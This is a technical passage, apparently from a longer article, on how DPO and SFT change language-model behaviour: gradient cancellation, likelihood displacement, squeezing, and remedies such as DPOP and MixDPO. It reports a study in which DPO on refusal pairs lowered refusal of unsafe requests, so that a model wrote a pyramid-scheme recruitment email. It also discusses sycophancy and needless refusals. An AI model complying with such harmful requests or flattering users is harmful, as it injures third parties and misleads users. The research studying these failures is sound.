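*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through the gradient in a simplified log-linear model, where an answer's log-ratio is a weighted sum of its features, φ(x, y), minus a constant for the prompt. One DPO step then changes the feature weights v by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\bigr].$$

A preference loss trains on the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one, so any feature that both have to the same degree cancels out. Suppose a user says that the Danube flows into the North Sea. The chosen answer is "Good question. No, it flows into the Black Sea." The rejected answer is "Good question. Yes, it flows into the North Sea." Both are short, polite and about rivers, so those features cancel and the update trains the model to correct the user rather than agree. SFT on the chosen answer would also reinforce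 the brevity and the politeness.

In a real language model, the cancellation is only partial. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to write structured data, shows that it is exact up to the first token where the answers differ, because until then the tokens and the text before them are identical. In this example, that covers "Good question." The words "it flows into the" also appear in both answers, but they follow different text, so their gradients needn't cancel. In structured data, part of DPO's update can therefore go to brackets and field names that don't affect whether the output is correct.

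Cancellation also limits what DPO can repair. If SFT has taught a model to open every reply with a stock phrase, and both answers in each pair open with it, the loss gives no direct push to remove it. Accidental differences between the answers don't cancel, so when the chosen answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, DPO will teach the model to write longer answers along with whatever the pairs were meant to teach.

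### Pairs from both kinds of prompt

Cancellation between two answers doesn't stop a change from spreading to other prompts, which is how imitation went wrong in the invented example of the 200 corrections. Suppose that the model can only correct the user or agree, and that ℓ is the log-odds of correcting. The two updates for a conversation with a mistaken user are then

$$\text{SFT: }(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\ell,\qquad \text{DPO: }\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta\ell,$$

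where p is the probability of correcting. Both losses push the weights in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Two hundred preference pairs with mistaken users would therefore spread to users who are right, just as 200 SFT examples do. At a similarity of k = 0.5, a margin of 20 would raise the share of users who are wrongly corrected from 12% to over 99.9%, and the loss would look excellent.

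Adding preference pairs in which the user is right repairs the model. In these pairs, agreement is the chosen answer and correction is the rejected one. The model that SFT damaged at k = 0.5 corrects 99.8% of mistaken users, but also 50% of users who are right. Training it on equal numbers of these pairs and pairs in which the user is mistaken brings wrongful corrections back down to 12% and raises the share of mistaken users it corrects to 99.97%. SFT on equal numbers of both kinds of example also brings wrongful corrections down to 12%, but the share of mistaken users corrected falls to just over 99%.

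In this two-answer model, nearly all of the correction comes from the two-sided prompts, and either loss works. Any larger advantage for DPO must come from factors the two-answer model leaves out. Real answers are long and share many features that can cancel. Developers can also sample the rejected answers from the damaged model, so that DPO lowers the probability of mistakes the damaged model actually makes.

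### What the reference model restrains

The reference model appears only in the weight. It can weaken the update from a pair but can't reverse it, because σ(−βm) is always positive. If every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets.

The loss has a finite optimal margin only when labels conflict. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and 20% prefer the other, the loss on that pair is lowest when βm = ln 4, a margin of about 14 at β = 0.1. With a single label per pair, as in many preference datasets, only the fading weight and the end of training limit the margin.

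The reference model also sets no minimum on either answer's probability, and it doesn't constrain the probabilities of answers outside the pair. The KL penalty in the older reinforcement learning method is broader because it covers whatever answers the model currently tends to give to the training prompts.

### Many models with the same loss

Because the loss depends only on a difference, very different models can have equally low loss. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) show this in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* with a prompt that has three possible answers and one preference pair. The first three rows below are their example. A softmax can't produce exact zeros, so the last two rows extend the example to cases without them.

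| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Third answer | SFT loss | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Best for SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also best for DPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Extension, model A | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.7999 | 1.61 | 0.40 |
| Extension, model B | 0.9 | 0.00045 | 0.09955 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

SFT loss is lowest only when the chosen answer has a probability of 1, while DPO loss reaches zero whenever the rejected answer has a probability of zero and the chosen one doesn't. In the third row, the chosen answer has become less likely than before training, and most of the probability has gone to an answer that wasn't in any comparison. Models A and B both make the chosen answer 2,000 times as likely as the rejected one, so DPO gives them the same loss, even though A gives the chosen answer only 20% of the time and B gives it 90%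 of the time.

The starting point, the optimizer and the shared weights determine which of these solutions training reaches. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) shows that a small enough step on a pair widens its margin but can still make individual tokens of the chosen answer less likely. In Yin and colleagues' own DPO runs, the chosen answer as a whole became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

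Yin and colleagues argue that this freedom is sometimes useful. If tests can verify that the chosen program is correct, moving probability elsewhere gains nothing, and SFT should be enough. If the aim is a fast program, a faster one than the chosen answer may exist, and DPO could move the model towards it. Their results on six coding tasks were consistent with this argument. SFT was more stable for correctness, security and sloppy code, while SFT followed by DPO did best for speed, complexity and conciseness.

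Training on a pair meant to reduce over-refusal can also raise the probability of a third answer outside the pair. That answer might be a better reply than the chosen one, or it might be another refusal in different words. The probabilities of two refusals usually fall together because they depend on many of the same weights, but the loss doesn't require this.

Several other preference losses change how tightly the data constrain the model. The best known are IPO (identity preference optimization), SimPO (simple preference optimization), ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization).

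| Method | Training data | Reference model | Main difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Aims at a fixed margin, so the push reverses if the margin overshoots |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Compares average log-probability per token and asks the chosen answer to lead by a set amount |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term that favours the chosen answer's odds over the rejected one's |
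| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Yes | Compares each answer's log-ratio with an estimate of the model's overall drift |

IPO limits how large the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities can become, but neither IPO nor SimPO constrains the absolute probability of the chosen answer. ORPO's SFT term pushes that probability up directly.

### Changes inside the model

A repaired model might have regained its old internal workings or learned to use the altered ones differently. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal structure behind sycophancy and repetition, where a model gets stuck repeating the same text.

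Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize repetition and sycophancy from the activity of internal units in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The classifiers needed only 20 to 61 units per model for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 units in total. The activity of the units they used varied mostly along a few directions, which together form a subspace. A median of 16 directions captured 90% of the variation for repetition, and a median of 8 did so for sycophancy. Amplifying the activity in the repetition subspace increased repetition in every model, so the subspace helps produce that behaviour.

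The comparison of training methods rests on just one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues trained it to show more or less of each behaviour, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO in the same direction. They then measured how far the subspace had turned:

$$S=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\vartheta_i,$$

where the ϑ_i are the angles between the old and new subspaces and r is the number of directions compared. An overlap of 1 means that the subspace hasn't moved, and 0 means that the new one is perpendicular to the old.

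| Training goal | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Less repetition | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses its existing structure. DPO was the only reward-based method in these runs. If they are right, a preference stage would act more like a threshold shift, and developers could adjust a behaviour without disturbing the distinctions it depends on.

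However, the experiment is weak evidence for this because SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high and ran for 100 to 600 steps, against 60 for DPO. The DPO runs also barely changed the model's behaviour. After SFT, the probability of a sycophantic answer was 0.89 in the run that encouraged sycophancy and 0.44 in the one that discouraged it. After DPO, it was 0.37 and 0.34. For repetition, the share of repeated three-character sequences in the output was slightly higher after DPO discouraged repetition (0.43) than after it encouraged repetition (0.40). Since DPO barely changed the behaviour, it is unsurprising that it barely changed the structure. A fairer comparison would match the two methods on how much they changed the behaviour.

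The evidence that DPO reweights the subspace is weaker than the evidence that it does not rewrite it. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's activity filled the subspace and how sensitive its behaviour was to changes there. In the DPO-only runs, both measures usually changed little. They interpret the figures as supporting a preserved structure more directly than any particular account of how its use changed.

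The runs that applied DPO after SFT are more relevant to repair. In all four, DPO moved the subspace further from the original. When the goal was less sycophancy, the DPO stage reduced the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.44 to 0.39, while overlap with the original subspace fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Behaviour can therefore improve without the original subspace being restored. But both stages pushed behaviour in the same direction, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when DPO opposes what SFT taught.

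### Does the contrast have to be in the loss?

The gradient does not establish that a model must train on wrong answers to learn to avoid them. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso et al., 2026) provides a useful test from code completion. The small models behind editor autocomplete fill a gap using the code before and after it. They often invent plausible methods, parameters, variables or imports that don't exist in the project.

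Erfanian and colleagues took about 400,000 such gaps from public code in eight programming languages. The chosen answer for each gap was the code the developer had written. Three frontier models wrote the rejected answers, making one plausible mistake at a time, such as replacing a method name with an invented one. The researchers selected about 100,000 of the 2.5 million resulting pairs, balancing them across languages and types of mistake. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on this same selection. SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO and ORPO used both answers in each pair.

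The main test was Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 gaps in code. The table shows how often each model reproduced the developer's code exactly. The figures in brackets are the rates after cutting each completion to the number of lines in the correct answer, so a model isn't penalized for continuing too long.

| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% (52.0%) | 42.9% (48.8%) |
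| SFT | 58.7% (59.2%) | 61.7% (61.8%) |
| ORPO | 59.7% (59.9%) | 62.4% (62.4%) |
| DPO | 13.3% (16.9%) | 24.2% (25.8%) |

SFT came within one point of ORPO without training on any rejected answers, while DPO made both models much worse. For this task, at least, the contrast between chosen and rejected answers doesn't have to be in the loss. Because ORPO includes an SFT term, the results also suggest that adding contrast to imitation helped little here and that contrast alone failed badly.

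Erfanian and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the selected cases were hard enough for the chosen answers alone to carry most of the useful information. The main dataset was hard even without filtering for difficulty, since 57% of the rejected answers fooled all three language models that judged them. In a separate test with 5,000 examples per group, the 7B model scored 32.7% after SFT on the easiest cases and 37.7% after SFT on the hardest. Difficulty therefore helps, although both scores are below the untrained model's 42.9%.

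Their other explanation is that autocomplete depends on stopping at the right place. SFT trains on short completions that end exactly where the gap ends, while DPO can favour anything that differs from the rejected answer, including text that runs on too long. The DPO models did run on, and cutting their output to length raised the 7B model's average similarity to the correct code from 0.36 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. But exact matches rose by only 1.6 points, while the gap between DPO and SFT was 37.5 points. Most of DPO's completions were therefore wrong even before they ran on, so poor stopping can't be the main cause of the collapse in exact matches.

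The collapse may have other causes. The two answers in each pair often differ by a single name, and *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that the chosen answer is especially likely to lose probability when only a few tokens differ. Training settings may also have contributed. Erfanian and colleagues report a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and no separate settings for DPO. If they used the same rate for DPO, it was ten times the rate in Wang and colleagues' DPO runs. There was also only one DPO run per model size. The collapse is a reason for caution about this setup, but it doesn't show that DPO fails in general.

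SFT's success depended heavily on the amount of data. With 5,000 randomly selected examples, the 7B model's score on Delulu fell from 42.9% to 18.7%, and with 20,000 it was 26.9%. It reached 61.7% with 50,000 and did not improve further with the full 100,000. Erfanian and colleagues ran DPO and ORPO only on the full set, so the study doesn't show whether a contrastive loss would have prevented the damage caused by training on a small set. That question matters more to developers who fine-tune a finished chat model on a few thousand examples.

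The 3B model also overgeneralized from the completions it imitated, nearly all of which were short. On a separate Python test with 118 gaps spanning several lines, SFT cut its exact matches from 32 to 13. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this drop to the model producing short completions where long ones were needed. ORPO did no better, with 11. Its rejected answers were as short as its chosen ones, so the contrast between them did almost nothing to discourage short completions, while its SFT term kept reinforcing them. DPO, which has no SFT term, still got 23, even though it did far worse on the main benchmark.

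## When does a preference loss make the right answer less likely?

A preference loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another can therefore leave it refusing less often. The risk is greatest when the model represents the two answers in similar ways.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred if training has lowered the loss but the chosen answers have a lower average log-probability than before:

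$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w\mid x).$$

The probability that the chosen answer loses goes to other answers. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same refusal in other words. It is catastrophic if they are much worse, such as instructions for a crime the model should have refused to help with. Several earlier papers had found that DPO lowers scores on mathematics problems. Razin and colleagues count this as a catastrophic case, because such problems have so few correct answers that almost any displacement does harm.

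The example with three possible answers showed that displacement can happen, but not how often real training causes it or where the probability goes.

### Training on a single prompt

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on models being too small, interference between many training examples, long answers, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing nearly all the complications. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and each answer was a single token. After light SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

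| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Fall in the chosen token's probability | Contrary tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

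When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" for "Yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that contradicted the chosen word. For example, training OLMo-1B to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

The table makes the effect look more lasting than it was, because it gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, and that fall can start from a peak in the middle of training. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was still more likely after 100 steps than at the start, so those runs don't meet the definition above. The contrary answers were also often temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 100 most of the probability was on "no" and "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. In the other two models,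 contrary words were among the biggest gainers in only a few runs.

The chosen token also lost probability in models that skipped the SFT stage, by between 0.10 and 0.99, so SFT isn't a necessary cause. But among these models, words with the opposite meaning gained probability only in Gemma-2B. Together, these runs show that a fall doesn't require any of the earlier explanations, but they are weaker evidence that it usually makes the opposite answer more likely.

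### How one answer's loss becomes another's gain

The explanation lies in how a model computes its scores. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Every token v in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output vector u_v. The token's raw score is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

$$z_v=u_v\cdot h.$$

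A DPO step on a pair of single-token answers changes both kinds of vector. It adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's output vector and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's. This raises the chosen token's score, lowers the rejected one's and leaves all the others alone. The step also moves h in the direction u_w − u_l, which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary:

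$$\Delta z_v\;\propto\;u_v\cdot(u_w-u_l).$$

Any token whose output vector points in the direction of the difference u_w − u_l gains, whether or not it appeared in the pair. In an invented model with three tokens, the first number in each vector stands for disagreement and the second for plainness. "Never" expresses more disagreement than "No" and is less plain. The table shows what happens when h moves by half of u_w − u_l, which is (−0.5, 1), while the output vectors stay fixed.

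| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −2.5 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

The loss has improved because "No" is now about 200 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But subtracting "Never" from "No" left a direction that points away from disagreement, and moving in that direction raised the probability of "Yes" the most.

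In the six real cases, Razin and colleagues split u_w − u_l into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six. With "No" preferred over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, so almost none of the movement in h was along the output vector for "No".

They also proved that the downward pressure on the chosen token grows with

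$$u_w\cdot u_l+\sum_{v\neq w,l}p_v\;u_v\cdot(u_w-u_l).$$

The first term is large when the two answers have similar output vectors. The second is large when the output vectors of tokens that are already likely point in the direction of the difference between the two answers' vectors. Large terms push the chosen token's probability down, while the change in the output vectors pushes it up, so the probability falls only if the downward effect is stronger. The proof describes a single instant of training and treats the hidden vectors as numbers that training can adjust freely, ignoring the network that computes them. Its value therefore depends on whether it predicts what happens in real models.

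### A similarity score for whole answers

Longer answers add a further influence, because the model computes a new hidden vector before each token. Razin and colleagues combine these in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}}\Bigr)-\Bigl\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Bigr\|^2.$$

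Here h with the subscript "x, y_{w,<k}" is the hidden vector after the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the chosen answer. The score is the dot product of the chosen and rejected answers' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score predicts a bigger fall in the chosen answer's probability. If the chosen sum is (3, 1) and the rejected sum is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected sum is (1, −2) instead, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

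The CHES score simplifies the underlying theorem by setting every coefficient to 1, whereas the theorem gives each pair of hidden vectors its own coefficient between −2 and 2. This is a rough approximation, since only about 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

CHES nevertheless predicted well which chosen answers would become less likely. The researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the groups with low scores the chosen answers became more likely. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor a measure that compared only the final hidden vectors predicted these falls. Across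 an ordinary dataset, shared wording is therefore a poor guide, although pairs that differ in only a few words may still be risky, as some studies have reported.

CHES also depends on answer length. Nearly all hidden vectors in current models point in broadly similar directions, so their sum is larger for a longer answer, and the score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that divides the first term by the product of the two answers' lengths and the second by the square of the chosen answer's length.

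### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues got the most worrying result when they tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, safer. Both models already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

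Because the models refused often, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Llama, for example, had originally refused twice to help recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the recruitment email.

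The models generated the answers themselves, so on-policy data didn't prevent the damage. It may even have contributed, because a model that usually refuses will usually produce two similar refusals. Refusal rates fell much as they had on the full dataset when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

They compared three ways of preventing the fall. The first added an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss. The second replaced the pairs with clearer ones, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that people had labelled. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores.

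| Training | Refusal rate | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | rose more than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

In the last row, filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen answers still lost a great deal of probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. A falling log-probability for the chosen answers is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that behaviour has got worse, so developers also need to read the model's new outputs.

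Filtering reduced the amount of training as well as changing its content. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, which fits in a single batch at the batch size of 32 that Razin and colleagues report, while the full dataset fills about twelve batches. A shorter run could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. The benefit also disappeared when the filter kept more than 15% of the pairs, so most of the pairs in this dataset had to be removed. The prompts were all unsafe, so the experiment can't show whether the filtered model also refused more harmless requests.

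Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually does this. Developers have used DPO successfully on many chat models, which suggests that displacement is often benign in general instruction data.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explained displacement differently. When training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, most of the probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely, which they called the squeezing effect. Ren attributes it to the misuse of gradient ascent, the part of the update that works like SFT in reverse.

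The effect follows from the softmax. Reversing the SFT update for a rejected answer y_l pushes each score by

$$p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y_l].$$

The rejected answer's score falls by 1 − p, which is largest when the answer is already very unlikely. Every other score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the favourite rises most. Suppose a model has four possible answers, and one training step changes each score by exactly this amount:

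| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A | After preferring C to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% | 17.4% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 21.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but it lowers B's by about six points and C's by more than three, and all of the lost probability goes to A. If A is a needless refusal and C is the helpful answer developers want, penalizing a strange answer like D makes the over-refusal worse. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the other answers, which is a further reason to sample the rejected answers from the damaged model.

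The last column adds the other half of the DPO update, the push towards a chosen answer. With C chosen and D rejected, the two pushes cancel exactly for A and B, so only the scores of C and D change, and C becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of one-token answers, the chosen answer always becomes more likely if the prompt's hidden vector stays fixed. Squeezing therefore can't explain displacement for such a pair, which requires the hidden vector to move.

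Squeezing can still matter for longer answers, because the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one cancel only partly after the answers diverge. DPO's weighting doesn't prevent this, since every pair starts with the same weight, however unlikely the rejected answer is.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, tried to fix this in models that work with images as well as text. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a "cooling weight",

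$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where ℓ̄ is the average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor marks how unlikely an answer must be to count as easy, and τ sets how sharply the weight changes. Very unlikely answers get a weight near zero, so training stops pushing them down. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 84.9 both before training and after ordinary DPO. It scored 86.2 after SFT and 89.6 with the new method. However, Zhang and colleagues also changed the SFT stage and drew most rejected answers from the model itself, so the comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the cooling weight.

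### Changing the balance between the two pushes

DPO gives the upward and downward pushes equal weight, which suggests another remedy: strengthen the push on the chosen answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out how much stronger it has to be. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, ρ the cosine of the angle between them, and a_w and a_l the weights that the loss gives them. A small training step then changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

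$$a_w\|g_w\|^2-a_l\,\rho\,\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|.$$

The first term is the chosen answer's own push. The second is the drag from pushing down the rejected answer, which uses many of the same weights in the model. A similar expression describes the rejected answer. When ρ is positive, as it usually is in fine-tuning, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{a_w}{a_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

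Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both answers become less likely, and above it, both become more likely. If ρ is 0.8 and the rejected answer's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one's, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both answers become less likely. If the gradients had the same length, the band would run from 0.8 to 1.25, and DPO would be inside it.

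Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. With DPO on Mistral-7B, it raised the average score on six general benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the run without calibration had collapsed. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25%, and five of the six other preference losses averaged about 36 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't collapsed, calibrating DPO raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3. Reward calibration therefore seems to help when a run has collapsed, but there is little sign that it improves a good run. Chen and colleagues didn't test refusals or hedging.

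DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), changes the balance only when the chosen answer has started to fall. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,-\Delta_\theta(y_w)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

As long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Once the chosen answer becomes less likely than that, the push on it becomes 1 + λ times as strong as the push on the rejected answer. In the example above, a λ of 0.5 would move the ratio from 1 to 1.5, which is inside the band. A λ of 2 would move it to 3, and both answers would become more likely until the chosen one was back to its likelihood under the reference model.

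An ordinary SFT term is active at every training step. Razin and colleagues show that it adds λ‖g_w‖², which is never negative, to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability changes. In their refusal experiment it prevented the fall, and in the code-completion tests by Erfanian and colleagues, ORPO, which includes such a term, did far better than plain DPO. However, an SFT term can bring back the overgeneralization that the preference stage was supposed to repair.

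### Sending hard pairs to SFT

Another option is to use the two losses on different pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called MixDPO. The UltraFeedback dataset gives each answer a quality rating. MixDPO first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ clearly, starting with the largest differences, and then uses SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining pairs. With a rating-difference threshold of 0.5, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs are used for SFT.

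MixDPO had mixed results compared with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 14.4% with MixDPO and 9.4% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, MixDPO did worse, with a win rate of 16.6% against 20.4% for DPO. MixDPO was also sensitive to the threshold. At 1.5, which sent about half of the pairs to SFT, the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was only 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training.

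Responses with close ratings don't necessarily have similar hidden vectors. Two essays can be equally good and have nothing in common, while "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly identical sentences with very different value. MixDPO would keep training on the dosage pair with DPO because its ratings would differ widely, but displacement could be a serious problem there. Pang and colleagues suggest that displacement is why pairs with close ratings do badly under DPO, but their benchmark scores can't confirm it.

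### Stopping once the chosen answer leads

Another remedy is to stop widening the gap once it is large enough. *Antislop* (2025), which aims to remove overused phrases from models' writing, trains on single tokens and weakens the training signal as the preferred token's lead approaches a set size. It also keeps the scores of other tokens close to their original values. This cut the overused phrases by about 90% while preserving performance on mathematics and general knowledge. DPO removed fewer of them and made the writing worse.

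Stopping early should limit displacement, because each further update on the pair can move probability elsewhere. But a target margin alone isn't enough. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, which has a target margin, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, even more than under DPO. Their settings put the target at a margin of 50, though, which may have been too high to have any effect. *Antislop* used much tighter control, but its results don't separate the effect of stopping from that of holding the other scores in place.

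### When the right and wrong answers look alike

These findings matter most when the better and worse answers share nearly all their content. A model asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened might reply "It opened in 1932" or "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not certain." The first answer is better if the model can reliably recall the date, and the second is better if it is guessing. A developer could build a preference pair from the same two sentences in either case.

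Such pairs isolate the hedge well because their shared content partly cancels, but their similarity also raises the risk of displacement. The two answers' gradients are likely to point in nearly the same direction, and the disentanglement band narrows as the gradients align. If the gradients have equal length and ρ is 0.99, the ratio of the two pushes has to stay between 0.99 and 1.01. Reward calibration could keep it there, but training would be slow because the chosen answer's progress at the middle of the band is proportional to 1 − ρ.

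Training a model to drop needless hedges probably displaces more probability than training it to add useful ones, because hedged answers tend to be longer. If all the hidden vectors were identical, the raw CHES score would be positive when the chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one and negative when it was longer. This is a prediction from the formula, since none of these experiments used hedging pairs.

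To learn when to hedge, a model also needs pairs that choose the hedge on some questions and pairs that reject it on others. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, such opposing pairs lower the probability of each other's chosen answers when the prompts have similar hidden vectors. A question the model can answer may look very similar to one it can't.

When a hedged answer loses probability, the effect depends on where that probability goes. A shift to another hedged answer changes nothing important, but a shift to a confident wrong date makes the model more overconfident, a fault that researchers also report after ordinary DPO. The loss can't distinguish these outcomes, and neither can a test that only checks whether the model prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one. Developers can detect the difference by sampling fresh answers during training, to questions the model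 can answer correctly and questions it can't, and counting how often it hedges on each type.

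## Is forgetting caused by the loss, the source of the data or the training settings?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviours through training on something new. It can be severe after SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general-ability scores. Researchers have blamed the imitation loss, training on answers the model wouldn't have written, and overly aggressive training settings. The corresponding remedies are a different loss, answers sampled from the model, and a lower learning rate, which takes by far the least effort.

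Most of the evidence comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, not with DPO. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which a program or reward model scores. It differs from SFT in both the loss and the source of the answers, so a simple comparison can't show which difference affects forgetting.

### Updates that skip some questions

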